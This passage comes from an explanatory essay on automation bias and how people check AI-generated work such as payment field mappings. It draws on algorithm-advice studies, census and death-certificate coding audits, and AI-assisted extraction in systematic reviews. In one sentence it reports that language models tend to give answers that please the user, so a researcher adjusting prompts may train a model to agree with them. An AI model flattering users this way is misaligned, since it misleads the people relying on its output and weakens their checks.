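| Skitka's flight simulator | A separate group watched the same gauges and missed very few of the events that the aid failed to announce | Automation bias, since people could do the task |
| The emissions study | Nothing | Overreliance only |
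| Virk and Liu | Nothing | Overreliance only |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Each person answered before seeing the advice, after practice scores close to chance | Mostly whether people abandon a guess |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same, with cadets who got 77% right in practice | Automation bias among cadets, less clearly among the public |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Each expert judged the same images two weeks earlier | Automation bias, mixed with ordinary changes of mind |

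A correct first answer is weak evidence of knowledge when there are only two options. Suppose a share K of people know the answer and everyone else guesses. The share who answer correctly is then

K + (1 − K) / 2

In the nine-country survey of the general public, 53% of practice answers were right, which gives a K (the estimated share of answers known rather than guessed) of 0.06. About nine in ten correct answers would then have been lucky guesses. The cadets got 77% right, which gives a K of 0.54, so only about three in ten of their correct answers would have been luck. When wrong advice led members of the public to change a correct answer, they were usually giving up a guess. Someone who is guessing has no contrary evidence to ignore, so taking advice is sensible.

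This model is a simplification, because many people have partial knowledge and some may have learned from the feedback during practice. But it helps to explain why a measure that works for pathologists can mislead when researchers apply it to beginners. The pathology study has a different weakness, because nobody repeated the estimates without the AI. Experts often disagree about these images, so some of the 38 abandoned judgements might have changed anyway.

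The marketing study is harder to classify. Participants probably could not have produced the statistical analyses themselves, so they most likely missed technical flaws out of ignorance. Missing the holiday flaw may be much closer to automation bias. If the researchers had asked other marketers why sales peak on certain dates, without showing them the AI's answer, many would probably have mentioned holidays. If so, reading the answer kept participants from using what they knew.

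Lack of knowledge also cannot explain the best-known cases from aviation. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message knew the rule they failed to apply. For field mappings, the published results of the schema-matching experiment do not report separately on the students who had no help, so we cannot tell how many people who accept a row like `net_amt` would have got it right from the documentation alone.

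## Whether objective tasks make people defer more

An unfamiliar field mapping might seem the ideal setting for automation bias. The checker is unsure of the material, and each row has a definite answer, which is the sort of question people expect a computer to get right. The claim that the bias is strongest in such work combines four assumptions:

1. People think machines are good at questions with a right answer.
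2. They therefore defer to machines more on such questions than on matters of taste or judgement.
3. People who don't know the material defer even more.
4. The extra deference is more than the tool's accuracy justifies.

All four have to hold, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

### What people think machines are good at

The belief that machines suit factual questions is well documented. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. It calls a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends on opinion or intuition. People saw analysing data and giving directions as very objective, and thought algorithms did both better than human experts. They thought the opposite about hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. According to the researchers,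 people credit machines with logic but not emotion or intuition.

A task can seem more objective when it is described differently. Boston University's research summary *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that also said objective, quantifiable data are the best basis for choosing whom to date.

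"Objective" has a looser meaning here than it does for a field mapping. An analyst can look up `net_amt` in two minutes, but nobody can look up next month's stock prices today, even though they are measurable facts.

### Deference on factual questions and matters of taste

Castelo and colleagues also advertised financial and dating advice, sometimes from a human adviser and sometimes from an algorithm. For dating advice, 0.5% of people clicked when the adviser was an algorithm and 2.1% when it was human. For financial advice, the figures were 1.6% and 1.8%. People were less reluctant to use an algorithm for financial advice, the more objective subject, but they did not prefer it to a human adviser. Clicks measure interest in the advice, not whether people would have followed it.

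Another of their experiments kept the task the same and changed its description. Participants decided how far to rely on an algorithm's prediction of a stock index after reading either that stock prices depend on numerical indicators or that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, which is good evidence that people defer more when a task seems objective. However, the gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. People who now use language models to write poems or discuss their feelings may already believe this, so the gap could be smaller today than in 2019.

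Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured deference with numbers. Participants made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. The researchers calculated

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. A person who first guesses 143 pounds, sees 163 and settles on 152 gives the advice a weight of 0.45. In each experiment, everyone saw the same advice, which was the average of many people's earlier answers. Only its label differed, so some people thought it came from an algorithm and others knew it came from people.

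| Task | Participants | Weight with the algorithm label | Weight with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess someone's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' places in the pop chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one stranger would judge another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The researchers chose these tasks to run from objective to subjective. Labelling advice as coming from an algorithm added 0.15, 0.16 and 0.12 to the weight people gave it, so the label mattered about as much for pop songs as for body weight. People gave the most weight to advice about the photograph, but they did the same with human advice. These experiments therefore give little support to the idea that having a right answer makes people defer more to machines in particular.

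The results on dating appear to conflict. People avoided the algorithm in the advertisements but favoured it in the prediction task. One possible reason is that the advertisements offered help with people's own love lives, while the predictions concerned two strangers.

*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking work. 349 people in the United Kingdom each marked five answers to economics questions as correct or incorrect. About half saw objective questions, such as what happens to the price of apples when a government adds a 24% tax. The rest saw questions of judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Antoniou told some people that economists had given the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and gave a third group no source. The answers were the same in every case, and three of the five were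 right.

For each person, Antoniou subtracted the number of answers marked incorrect from the number marked correct. The AI's answers scored 0.12 higher than the economists' on the objective questions and 0.26 lower on the subjective ones. Both differences are in the direction the claim predicts, but neither was statistically significant, and neither was the gap between them. Antoniou estimated that the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

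Naming a source did make people accept more answers on the objective questions. People who thought the answers came from an AI accepted about 2.3 of the five, against 1.7 for people who saw no source, and naming economists as the source had much the same effect. The increase on the subjective questions was smaller and not significant, but the difference between the two kinds of question wasn't significant either. Three of the five answers were right, so all these groups accepted too few on average. The score doesn't show whether the extra answers people accepted were right or wrong, which is what matters for a table of mappings.

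### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

People defer more on harder tasks, but most of the increase has little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. Across three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs, some easy and some hard. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people.

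In the first experiment, the advice was always the true number. People gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's added 0.11 to its weight on easy photographs, and a further 0.036 on top of that on hard ones. The weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.17 between easy and hard photographs, and only a fifth of that rise was specific to the algorithm. The extra weight on hard photographs was almost the same in the other two experiments, at 0.038 and 0.037. In one of them, 514 people each saw both labels, and they did not give the algorithm's advice significantly more weight than the crowd's on easy photographs.

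The third experiment included bad advice, which was double the true number. People gave it less weight than good advice, by 0.11 if it came from the crowd and by about 0.15 if it came from the algorithm. This difference changed by 0.146 on hard photographs. If that coefficient is coded like the others for quality, people gave good advice hardly any more weight than bad advice when the photograph was hard. That would matter more to an organisation checking its tables than the small extra weight people gave to algorithms, because the checker's job is to tell good advice from bad.

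A difficult task can still be familiar, though. Everyone knows how to count people, and a large crowd only makes counting slower. In the cost rule, a hard photograph mainly raises the effort of checking (c), while not knowing what "net" means also lowers the chance of spotting the error (d).

Familiarity with an algorithm and familiarity with the subject seem to have opposite effects on deference. Castelo and colleagues report that people rely more on algorithms they have already used, such as Netflix recommendations, which suggests that an analyst would defer less to a new mapping tool. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, two of them about world politics. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, while the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm and made more accurate forecasts with it.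 The professionals were also older on average and more often male (67 of the 70 were men), so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how professional tutors and people recruited online made judgements about tutoring. Some participants saw no AI suggestions, and they made fewer mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong than those who saw its suggestions. When people saw only the AI's verdict, the tutors answered 66% of those questions incorrectly, against 76% for the online participants. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. This hints that the tutors were better at resisting wrong advice, not just better at the task, which would support the idea that inexperience adds to deference. However, judgements about tutoring leave more room for opinion than field mappings do.

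### Whether the deference is excessive

People often give machines less weight than they deserve. Logg and colleagues tested this with 671 people, who received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. If everyone's errors are independent and about equally large, the most accurate weight for the average of n other estimates is

n / (n + 1)

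which is 0.5 for one person and 0.997 for 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They preferred the algorithm, but they fell short of the ideal weight by 0.26 for the person and by 0.66 for the algorithm.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in an experiment with generative AI. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 for each diagram it drew correctly.

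| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The bids were below the expected reward at every error rate, and they fell by only $0.06 while the expected reward fell by $0.20, so people undervalued the good tool much more than the poor one. But people had to write their own requests, so some low bids may reflect doubts about their own ability or the effort involved.

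Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off the tool more than failures on complex ones, because they are more surprising. People bid an average of $0.23 to use the tool after it failed on simple diagrams and $0.25 after it failed on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. Nobody in the experiment had to find an error in a finished piece of work. If the same is true of checking tables, someone who finds a silly mistake, such as a misspelt error code, will become hardly more suspicious than someone who finds a subtle one.

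In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues likewise concluded that both the cadets and the public discounted correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But their count of discounted advice probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

None of this rules out automation bias in checking, since people can underrate a tool and still miss its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that how often people agree with an AI or change their answers doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Weight on advice doesn't show this either. When nearly all the advice is good, as in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, following it more closely almost always helps, so the results can't show whether people defer too much.

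| Study | Task | Could people settle the answer themselves? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues | Seek advice, predict a stock index | No | Clicks on advertisements, reliance on a prediction |
| Logg and colleagues | Estimate a weight, make forecasts | No | Weight on advice |
| Bogert and colleagues | Estimate the size of a crowd | Only by slow counting | Weight on advice |
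| Anthis and colleagues | Have an AI draw diagrams | They saw no results until the end | Price people would pay to use the tool |
| Antoniou | Mark economics answers | Partly, by reasoning | Answers accepted minus answers rejected |
| Beck and colleagues | Check emission figures | Yes, from the table and the rules on the screen | Wrong values passed and right values rejected |

Only the last study resembles checking a table, and it did not vary how objective the task was.

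### When the source can settle the question

Objective tasks can also be the easiest to check. A person can use the payment service's documentation to prove that `net_amt` is the wrong field, but no document can prove that a song will reach tenth place next week. If people use such evidence when they have it, they should accept fewer errors on objective tasks, even if they trust machines more there.

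Some evidence suggests that objective tasks make people defer more. Ziadeh and Knoche list eight studies that found automation bias (they report nine but count one twice) and four that found little or none. Four of the eight asked people to make predictions, for which no source could supply the answer. In all four studies that found little or no bias, experts worked on tasks in their own field. Many of the participants who showed the bias were online workers with no stake in the outcome, so it is unclear whether the tasks or the people explain the difference.

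*Stuck on Suggestions* notes that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task to do, and that the complexity of verifying the output may be one reason. The emissions study fits this explanation. Every value in it was either right or wrong, yet people caught far more misspelt or invented numbers than numbers that broke the definition rules. Whether a task has a right answer seems to matter less than whether the checker can use the source to find it.

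When a task has a right answer, people may therefore expect fewer errors from the tool, but they may also be able to find its errors more quickly. Unfamiliarity weakens the second effect, because documentation is little help to someone who doesn't understand it. The best argument that people defer more on tasks that are both objective and unfamiliar is that such tasks could make them confident in the tool without giving them an easy way to check it.

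The effects need not add up, however. Suppose that, because people think computers are good at factual questions, a checker halves their estimate of the chance that a row is wrong, from 6% to 3%. As before, checking a row takes 2 minutes and an error costs 60:

| Checker | Expected saving at 6% | Expected saving at 3% | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the material (spots 80% of errors) | 2.88 minutes | 1.44 minutes | Stops checking |
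| Doesn't know it (spots 31%) | 1.12 minutes | 0.56 minutes | None, as checking wasn't worthwhile anyway |

In this example, the belief changes only the behaviour of the checker who knows the material. The other checker lets more errors through overall, but not because the task is objective.

### An experiment that varies both

It is hard to find published experiments that vary both objectivity and familiarity and then count the errors people approve with the source in view, and there may be none. The claim that people defer more on objective, unfamiliar tasks combines separate findings about beliefs, advice and experience, mostly from tasks with nothing to look up. A two-by-two experiment could test it directly.

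The researchers would give every analyst the same documentation and the same payment mapping, which would be mostly correct but contain a few wrong rows. To vary how objective the task seems, they could borrow Castelo and colleagues' method and change only its description. Half of the analysts would read that the documentation settles every row, and the other half would read that matching fields takes judgement about what each system's designers intended. To vary familiarity, the researchers would randomly choose half of the analysts for an hour of training in payment terms and give the rest an hour on something unrelated.

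Within each of the four combinations, some analysts would check the tool's mapping and others would make the mapping from the documentation alone. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara (2026) proposes a similar comparison, in which researchers would extract data from published studies either without AI or with it as an assistant, judge or independent second coder. Macnamara also suggests having independent researchers look for errors in the unaided group's work, so that that work can serve as a standard.

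As before, the tool's effect is the difference between the error rates with and without its mapping. These invented results would support the claim:

| Description of the task | Training in payment terms | Pass the tool's error | Make the same error alone | Difference due to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documentation settles every row | Yes | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| The documentation settles every row | No | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
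| Matching takes judgement | Yes | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Matching takes judgement | No | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Here the tool does the most harm when the task seems objective and the analysts are untrained. Lack of training adds 10 points to the tool's effect when the task seems objective and none when it seems a matter of judgement. If the differences in the last column were all about 15 points, the claim would be false, even though untrained analysts would still pass far more errors than trained ones.

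Detecting the 10-point difference would take roughly 4,500 people, with about 565 in each of the eight groups. This assumes that analysts' individual error rates have a standard deviation of 30 points and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Asking each analyst to work on two mappings, one with each description, would reduce that number. About 16 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect the 30-point effect on untrained analysts, so an organisation that only wants to know how far a tool misleads its own staff could run that smaller test.

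## Whether the checker should see the tool's answer first

The experiments proposed above compare analysts who check a tool's mapping with analysts who make their own from the documentation. An organisation can use the same comparison in its work by having the checker redo the mapping without seeing the tool's table, then looking at where the two tables differ. Statistical offices have weighed this choice since the 1960s, when clerks coded written answers on census forms and other clerks checked the codes.

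The main reason to show checkers the tool's answer first is that agreeing with a row is quicker than working it out. But people tend to miss many errors when they have an answer in front of them.

### The two procedures on the payment tables

In dependent verification, the checker goes through the payment mapping row by row. For the row that pairs `net_amt` with `gross_amount`, they look up both fields, compare the definitions, and keep or change the row. For the error catalogue, they look up E101, E117 and E140, find that all three descriptions are right, and sign it off without looking up E126, which the tool left out.

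Independent verification takes four steps:

1. The checker receives the documentation of both systems and an empty table that lists only the ledger's fields.
2. For each ledger field, they look for the matching payment field. At `gross_amount` they read that the ledger wants the sum the customer paid, and they choose `charge_amt`. For the catalogue, they go through the documentation and write down every code.
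3. A short program lines up the checker's tables with the tool's and lists the differences.
4. Someone settles each difference by going back to the documentation.

The comparison might look like this:

| Item | Tool's answer | Checker's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gross_amount` | `net_amt` | `charge_amt` | They differ, and the documentation supports the checker |
| `posting_date` | `paid_at` | `paid_at` | They agree, so nobody looks again |
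| E126 | no row | Charge accepted, payout held | They differ, and the documentation supports the checker |
| E140 | Duplicate request | no row | They differ, and the documentation supports the tool |

The comparison also showed that the checker had overlooked E140. It can expose any error that only the tool or only the checker has made. But if the checker had also chosen `net_amt`, the tables would have agreed and the error would have passed, with what looked like independent confirmation.

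### Reading from the source outward

Checkers find E126 through independent verification because they start from the documentation. They can also do this with the tool's table in view, by taking each code in the documentation in turn and ticking it off in the table. They will then find that E126 has no row. For a short list of codes, this takes little more time than an ordinary review.

It can help with the mapping too. A checker who goes through the payment service's fields will reach `charge_amt`, which has no row in the tool's table. That field holds the sum the customer paid, so the missing row might lead the checker to ask where the ledger gets that sum, and then to find the wrong row. In a large system, where many fields have no counterpart, an unmatched field is a much weaker clue.

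Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report experiments on two kinds of checking in which the checker could see the first person's work. Control coders, who reviewed the codes that other clerks had assigned, missed at least half of the errors. People who reviewed lists of the housing units in an area, from which a survey would draw its sample, added 81% of the units missing from the first list. They may have done better than the coders because they could compare the list with the buildings themselves, which resembles going through the documentation code by code, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

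Screening research papers raises the same problem. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, had GPT-5 and a specialised program rank abstracts by how likely they were to belong in a review. Some studies in the original reviews did not rank highly, so a person who read only the top of the list would have missed them. The researchers conclude that people still need to read every abstract.

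A checker who starts from the source may still read too little of it. Macnamara warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have covered everything when they have covered only what the AI presented. A careful reviewer of a research paper also reads its supplementary files and earlier versions, which a tool given only the main article has not processed. Similarly, if the payment service announces new error codes in release notes that the tool did not use, a checker who opens only the tool's sources will miss those codes.

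### Clerks who check clerks

The longest record of both procedures comes from official statistics and predates AI. Clerks produced the answers in these studies, so the studies can't show how much people defer to machines. Otherwise the checker is in much the same position, with a finished answer, a source, and the choice to keep the answer or change it.

In Sweden's 1965 census, the clerks who reviewed the codes could see the first clerk's answer. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes a later test of that review. Three skilled coders each coded a sample of the forms without seeing the earlier codes, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct. In one of the samples, the results for an easy item and a hard one were:

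| Item | Wrong codes before review | Wrong codes after review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the head of the household (one-digit code) | 19 of 1,147 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry (three-digit code) | 80 of 548 | 53 | 34% |

The review removed a smaller share of the errors on the harder item, which had far more errors. The figures may understate how well the review worked, because a clerk who agreed with one of the three skilled coders against the other two still counted as wrong. Even so, Statistics Sweden often used the rule of thumb that half of the wrong codes remain after a dependent check.

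By 1986 the agency had largely replaced dependent verification with independent verification, even though it cost more. Dependent verification is quick, cheap and easy to fit into the work. In the 1965 census it cost somewhat more than a fifth as much as the original coding, although clerks checked only a sample of some of the material. Independent verification of everything costs about as much as the original coding, and supervisors take longer to learn that a clerk's work is getting worse.

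One way to limit the cost is to bring in a third coder only when the first two disagree, as the Swedish and US censuses did in 1970. If two coders already agree, a third can't change the majority.

### The death-certificate study

The most detailed comparison is from the United States, where medical coders turned the causes of death on almost two million certificates a year into numerical codes. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, took 8,973 certificates from 1974 that had already gone through the normal process, in which three people coded each sampled certificate independently. They then added three more coders. One checked the original codes with those codes in view. One, an expert, saw the original codes and those of a second coder. Another expert worked alone, and the researchers used her codes, corrected for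 her own mistakes, as the best measure of the truth. (Several people took turns in each role.)

Each method gave its own estimate of how often the original coder had been wrong:

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Expert working alone (best measure of the truth) | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority decides | 3.75% |
| One checker with the original codes in view | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, expert settles differences | 3.05% |

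The checkers who saw the original codes appear to have done nearly as well as the three independent coders, and better than two coders and an expert. But an estimated error rate doesn't measure the share of errors a method finds, because missed errors and false alarms can cancel out.

The original coders had made 1,180 errors. The dependent checkers found 811 of them, missed 369 and marked 357 correct codes as wrong. They therefore reported 1,168 errors, a rate of 4.24%. That is almost exactly the true figure, even though they missed nearly a third of the errors. Harris and French lowered the rate to 3.67% to allow for ambiguous cases in which the original code was also acceptable.

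In the terms used for mappings, undercorrection was 31% and overcorrection about 1.3%, which gives a d′ of about 2.7, against 1.8 for the checker in the earlier example. At these rates, someone checking a 200-row mapping with 10 wrong rows would miss about three of the errors and add two or three new ones. This is a good result for dependent verification, and it seems better than what the same office achieved in ordinary work. The office's estimated error rate was 2.5% in 1973, when it used dependent verification, and 3.2% in 1974, when it used three independent coders with almost the same staff and instructions. The estimate probably rose because the new method found errors that the old one had missed, not because the coding had become worse.

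Harris and French credit the good result largely to the conditions of the study. The dependent checkers were among the best coders in the office, knew that others would review their work, and had no time pressure. In 1973, the office had paid cash awards for high output and rarely reviewed the checkers' decisions. Checkers also had to retype a record only if they changed it, so agreeing was less work. Harris and French doubt that an office could maintain the study's conditions day to day. Offices often choose dependent verification because they are short of time, and reviewing the checkers' work uses up much of the time saved.

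The study is less favourable to independent verification than its reputation suggests. When two people coded independently and an expert settled their differences, the expert decided only 2,055 of 27,952 codes and attributed 852 errors to the original coder. At most 140 of those were wrongly attributed, so this method found roughly 60% to 72% of the errors, against 69% for the dependent checkers. The main advantage of independent verification was fewer false alarms. The stronger evidence for it is that dependent checkers often miss half of the errors or more under ordinary conditions. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that they missed 30% to 70%, depending on the difficulty of the coding.

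### Errors that both readers make

Independent verification found fewer errors than one might expect because the two coders sometimes made the same mistake. The expert who settled their differences had also coded every record herself. Roughly a quarter of the errors she would have identified were in codes on which the two coders agreed, so she would not have seen them in normal practice.

One cause is that people read instructions carelessly. Lyberg describes a rule that assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, followed by another rule that changes it to 123 if a second condition is present. Two coders who stop after the first rule will agree on 111 and outvote the one who read on. In the death-certificate study, when two coders outvoted a third, the expert working alone accepted the outvoted code in about 23% of cases, sometimes accepting the majority's code as well.

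A tool and a person can also make the same mistake, since both often match fields by name. Someone who doesn't know the difference between gross and net may choose `net_amt` even without seeing the tool's answer.

This limits what hiding the answer can achieve. Let u be the share of the tool's wrong rows that checkers pass with the answer in view, and s the share on which they would give the same wrong answer by themselves. If whoever settles the differences always finds the right answer, dependent verification leaves u of the errors and independent verification leaves s. The gain is

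u − s

which, by the test set out earlier, is essentially the automation bias. In the earlier example where 60 of 100 analysts made the tool's error unaided, hiding its answer would prevent only 15 of 75 errors.

Agreement also means less if the checker has influenced the tool. Macnamara points out that a researcher who keeps adjusting a language model's instructions may be training it to agree with them, especially since these models tend to give answers that please the user. The comparison would then mostly reflect one person's view. She also doubts the proposal to bring in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. The second person would see few papers and might not learn the material well enough to judge the difficult cases.

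### AI-assisted extraction in systematic reviews

The strongest case for letting checkers see the tool's answer comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and combine their results. Reviewers copy details such as patient numbers and outcomes from each paper into a table. Cochrane, which sets standards for medical reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently, although in quicker reviews one person may extract the data and another check it.

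In a study inside six ongoing reviews, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of filling in these tables. In one, a version of the language model Claude extracted the data and a person verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry judged the results. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 papers:

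| Measure | AI extraction, human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of reported items captured correctly (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted items that were right (positive predictive value) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. This is good evidence that an organisation choosing between these two processes can let a tool write the first draft.

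The study is weaker evidence about how the person should check the draft, because it compared whole processes. A good result could come from a good first draft, good checking or both. The study doesn't report how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught, and no reviewers extracted the data themselves and then compared it with Claude's. The two positive figures in the table also point to the weakness of checking a finished table. Nearly everything in the finished table was right, but about a tenth of what should have been there was missing or wrong, and missed items were the most common error in both methods.

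Other results vary a good deal. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction was accurate for 73% of items on average, with 13% incorrect and 8% missing. Incorrect entries were most common for costs, at 25%. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, which searched for studies published since January 2025, concludes that AI-assisted extraction is about as accurate as human extraction overall. But it reports accuracy as low as 37% on some tasks, and missing data remained common.

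Checkers do make changes to AI output. For *Mapping Randomized Controlled Trials of Family- and Community-Centered Healthcare Interventions*, Microsoft's Copilot extracted the data, and two people checked it in turn. They amended the entries for 43 of 76 publications, mostly to make the wording consistent or calculate figures that the papers did not state. Nobody extracted the same data independently, so the number of amendments doesn't show how many errors remained.

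A larger comparison may not settle the matter either. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan published in June, will compare two teams on 100 clinical trials. In one team, a person will extract the data and another will verify it. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 will do the extraction and a person will verify it. Both teams therefore use dependent verification. The adjudicator will look up the right answer only where the teams disagree, so any error they share will go uncounted.

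Reviewers can also extract the data themselves first and use the AI as the second reader. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 92.4% of the model's answers were correct or satisfactory and 5.2% were false. False answers were more common when the source paper did not report the information. A checker who sees only the tool's table may miss an invented answer, but comparing the table with a person's own extraction reveals it, because the person will have left that entry blank.

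In the review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently before consulting Claude's version. This order prevents the tool from influencing their extraction but doesn't save them any time on it.

### Answering before seeing the output

In an intermediate arrangement, the same person answers, sees the tool's answer, and then decides, so nobody else has to settle a difference. For example, the checker writes `charge_amt` beside `gross_amount`, sees that the tool chose `net_amt`, and keeps or changes their answer.

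"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, including one in which people made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. Together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but it is not clear how much of that reduction came from answering first. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

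Checkers who answer first may still change their minds when they see the tool's answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* judged every image by themselves first, and they still gave up some correct judgements for the AI's wrong ones. A written first answer at least leaves a record. If a checker changes `charge_amt` to `net_amt`, a colleague can see the change and ask why. Without that record, a row that someone accepted unread looks the same as one they checked.

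The opposite risk is that people cling to a wrong first answer, since they tend to give more weight to evidence that supports what they already believe. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate before they see the AI's output and its sources. They acknowledge that an early human error can become an anchor, and that compulsory checks can become a formality or make someone more attached to a mistaken view. They have not yet tested the procedure with accountants. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave an algorithm's advice too little weight after making their own estimate. Everyone answered first, though, so we can't tell whether answering first made them discount the advice more.

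Clinging matters most when the tool is better than the checker. Suppose, as before, that the tool gets 95% of 200 rows right and a checker working alone gets 90%. If their errors are unrelated, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, one row is wrong in both tables. Another 9 are wrong only in the tool's table and 19 only in the checker's. The two tables differ on 28 rows, and the tool is right on 19 of them. What remains wrong depends on how the checker settles these differences:

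| How the checker settles the 28 differences | Wrong rows left |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 20 |
| Always takes the tool's answer | 10 |
| Looks up each one and always gets it right | 1 |
| Looks up each one and gets nine in ten right | about 4 |

The gain comes from checking the documentation again when the checker and the tool disagree. It would help if someone else did this without knowing which answer was the tool's, because they would have no first answer to defend and no reason to favour the tool.

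### When each procedure is worth its price

The cost rule from earlier can be extended to this choice. With p (the share of rows that are wrong) and L (the minutes an undetected error costs) as before, hiding the answer saves, per row,

p × (u − s) × L

Suppose a checker takes 2 minutes to review a row with the tool's answer in view and 5 minutes to work out the answer independently. Reviewing 200 rows takes 400 minutes. Working them out takes 1,000 minutes, and settling 28 differences at 2 minutes each adds 56. Independent verification therefore takes 656 minutes longer, or about 3.3 minutes per row.

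| Situation | Rows wrong (p) | Cost of an error (L) | Gain from hiding the answer (u − s) | Saving per row | Worth 3.3 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good tool, ordinary errors | 5% | 60 minutes | 40 points | 1.2 minutes | No |
| Poor tool, ordinary errors | 20% | 60 minutes | 40 points | 4.8 minutes | Yes |
| Fairly good tool, serious errors | 5% | 600 minutes | 40 points | 12 minutes | Yes |
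| The same, but the checker doesn't know the subject | 5% | 600 minutes | 5 points | 1.5 minutes | No |

The 40 points come from assuming that checkers pass half of the wrong rows when they can see the tool's answer, which is Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb, and would make a tenth of the same errors working alone. With that gain, if the tool gets 5% of rows wrong, hiding the answer is worthwhile only if avoiding an error saves more than about 165 minutes. Avoiding an error in how a ledger records income could easily save that much, but avoiding a misspelt description in an error catalogue probably would not.

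In the last situation, neither procedure works well, because the checker would make most of the tool's errors anyway. The money would be better spent on an hour's training or on a checker who knows the subject. The calculation also leaves out missing rows, which the independent method routinely finds. If missing rows are the main worry, it is much cheaper to read through the source with the table in view and check that each item appears in it.

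A further argument for letting the better worker go first comes from Lyberg, who imagines one group of coders who get 10% of codes wrong and another who get 20% wrong, and assumes that each would catch half of the other's errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10% of the codes end up wrong. If they swap roles, only 5% do. By the same reasoning, if a tool gets 5% of rows wrong and an analyst gets 10% wrong, the tool should draft the mapping and the analyst should check it. That would leave 2.5% of rows wrong, against 5% if the analyst drafted and the tool checked. However, the two may not catch the same share of errors, since a tool can review the 200th row as quickly as the first.

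An organisation can use different methods for different rows. *Coding of survey responses* (Svensson, 2011) describes a routine at Statistics Sweden in which a second coder independently recodes at least 5% of records and someone settles the differences. The routine is mainly meant to show which coders or reference lists need improvement, and less to correct the records. For mappings, such a sample would give an estimate of p that doesn't depend on the tool's reputation or on checkers who have already seen its answers.

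The sample has to be large enough, though. In a mapping of 200 rows with 10 errors, a 5% sample is only 10 rows, and there is a 59% chance that none of them is wrong. With 30 rows, the chance is still 19%. The organisation would therefore learn little from a single small mapping, but sampling 10 rows from each of 20 similar mappings would give it 200 rows that people had worked out without seeing the tool's answer.

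## Whether explanations, warnings, incentives and selective checking help

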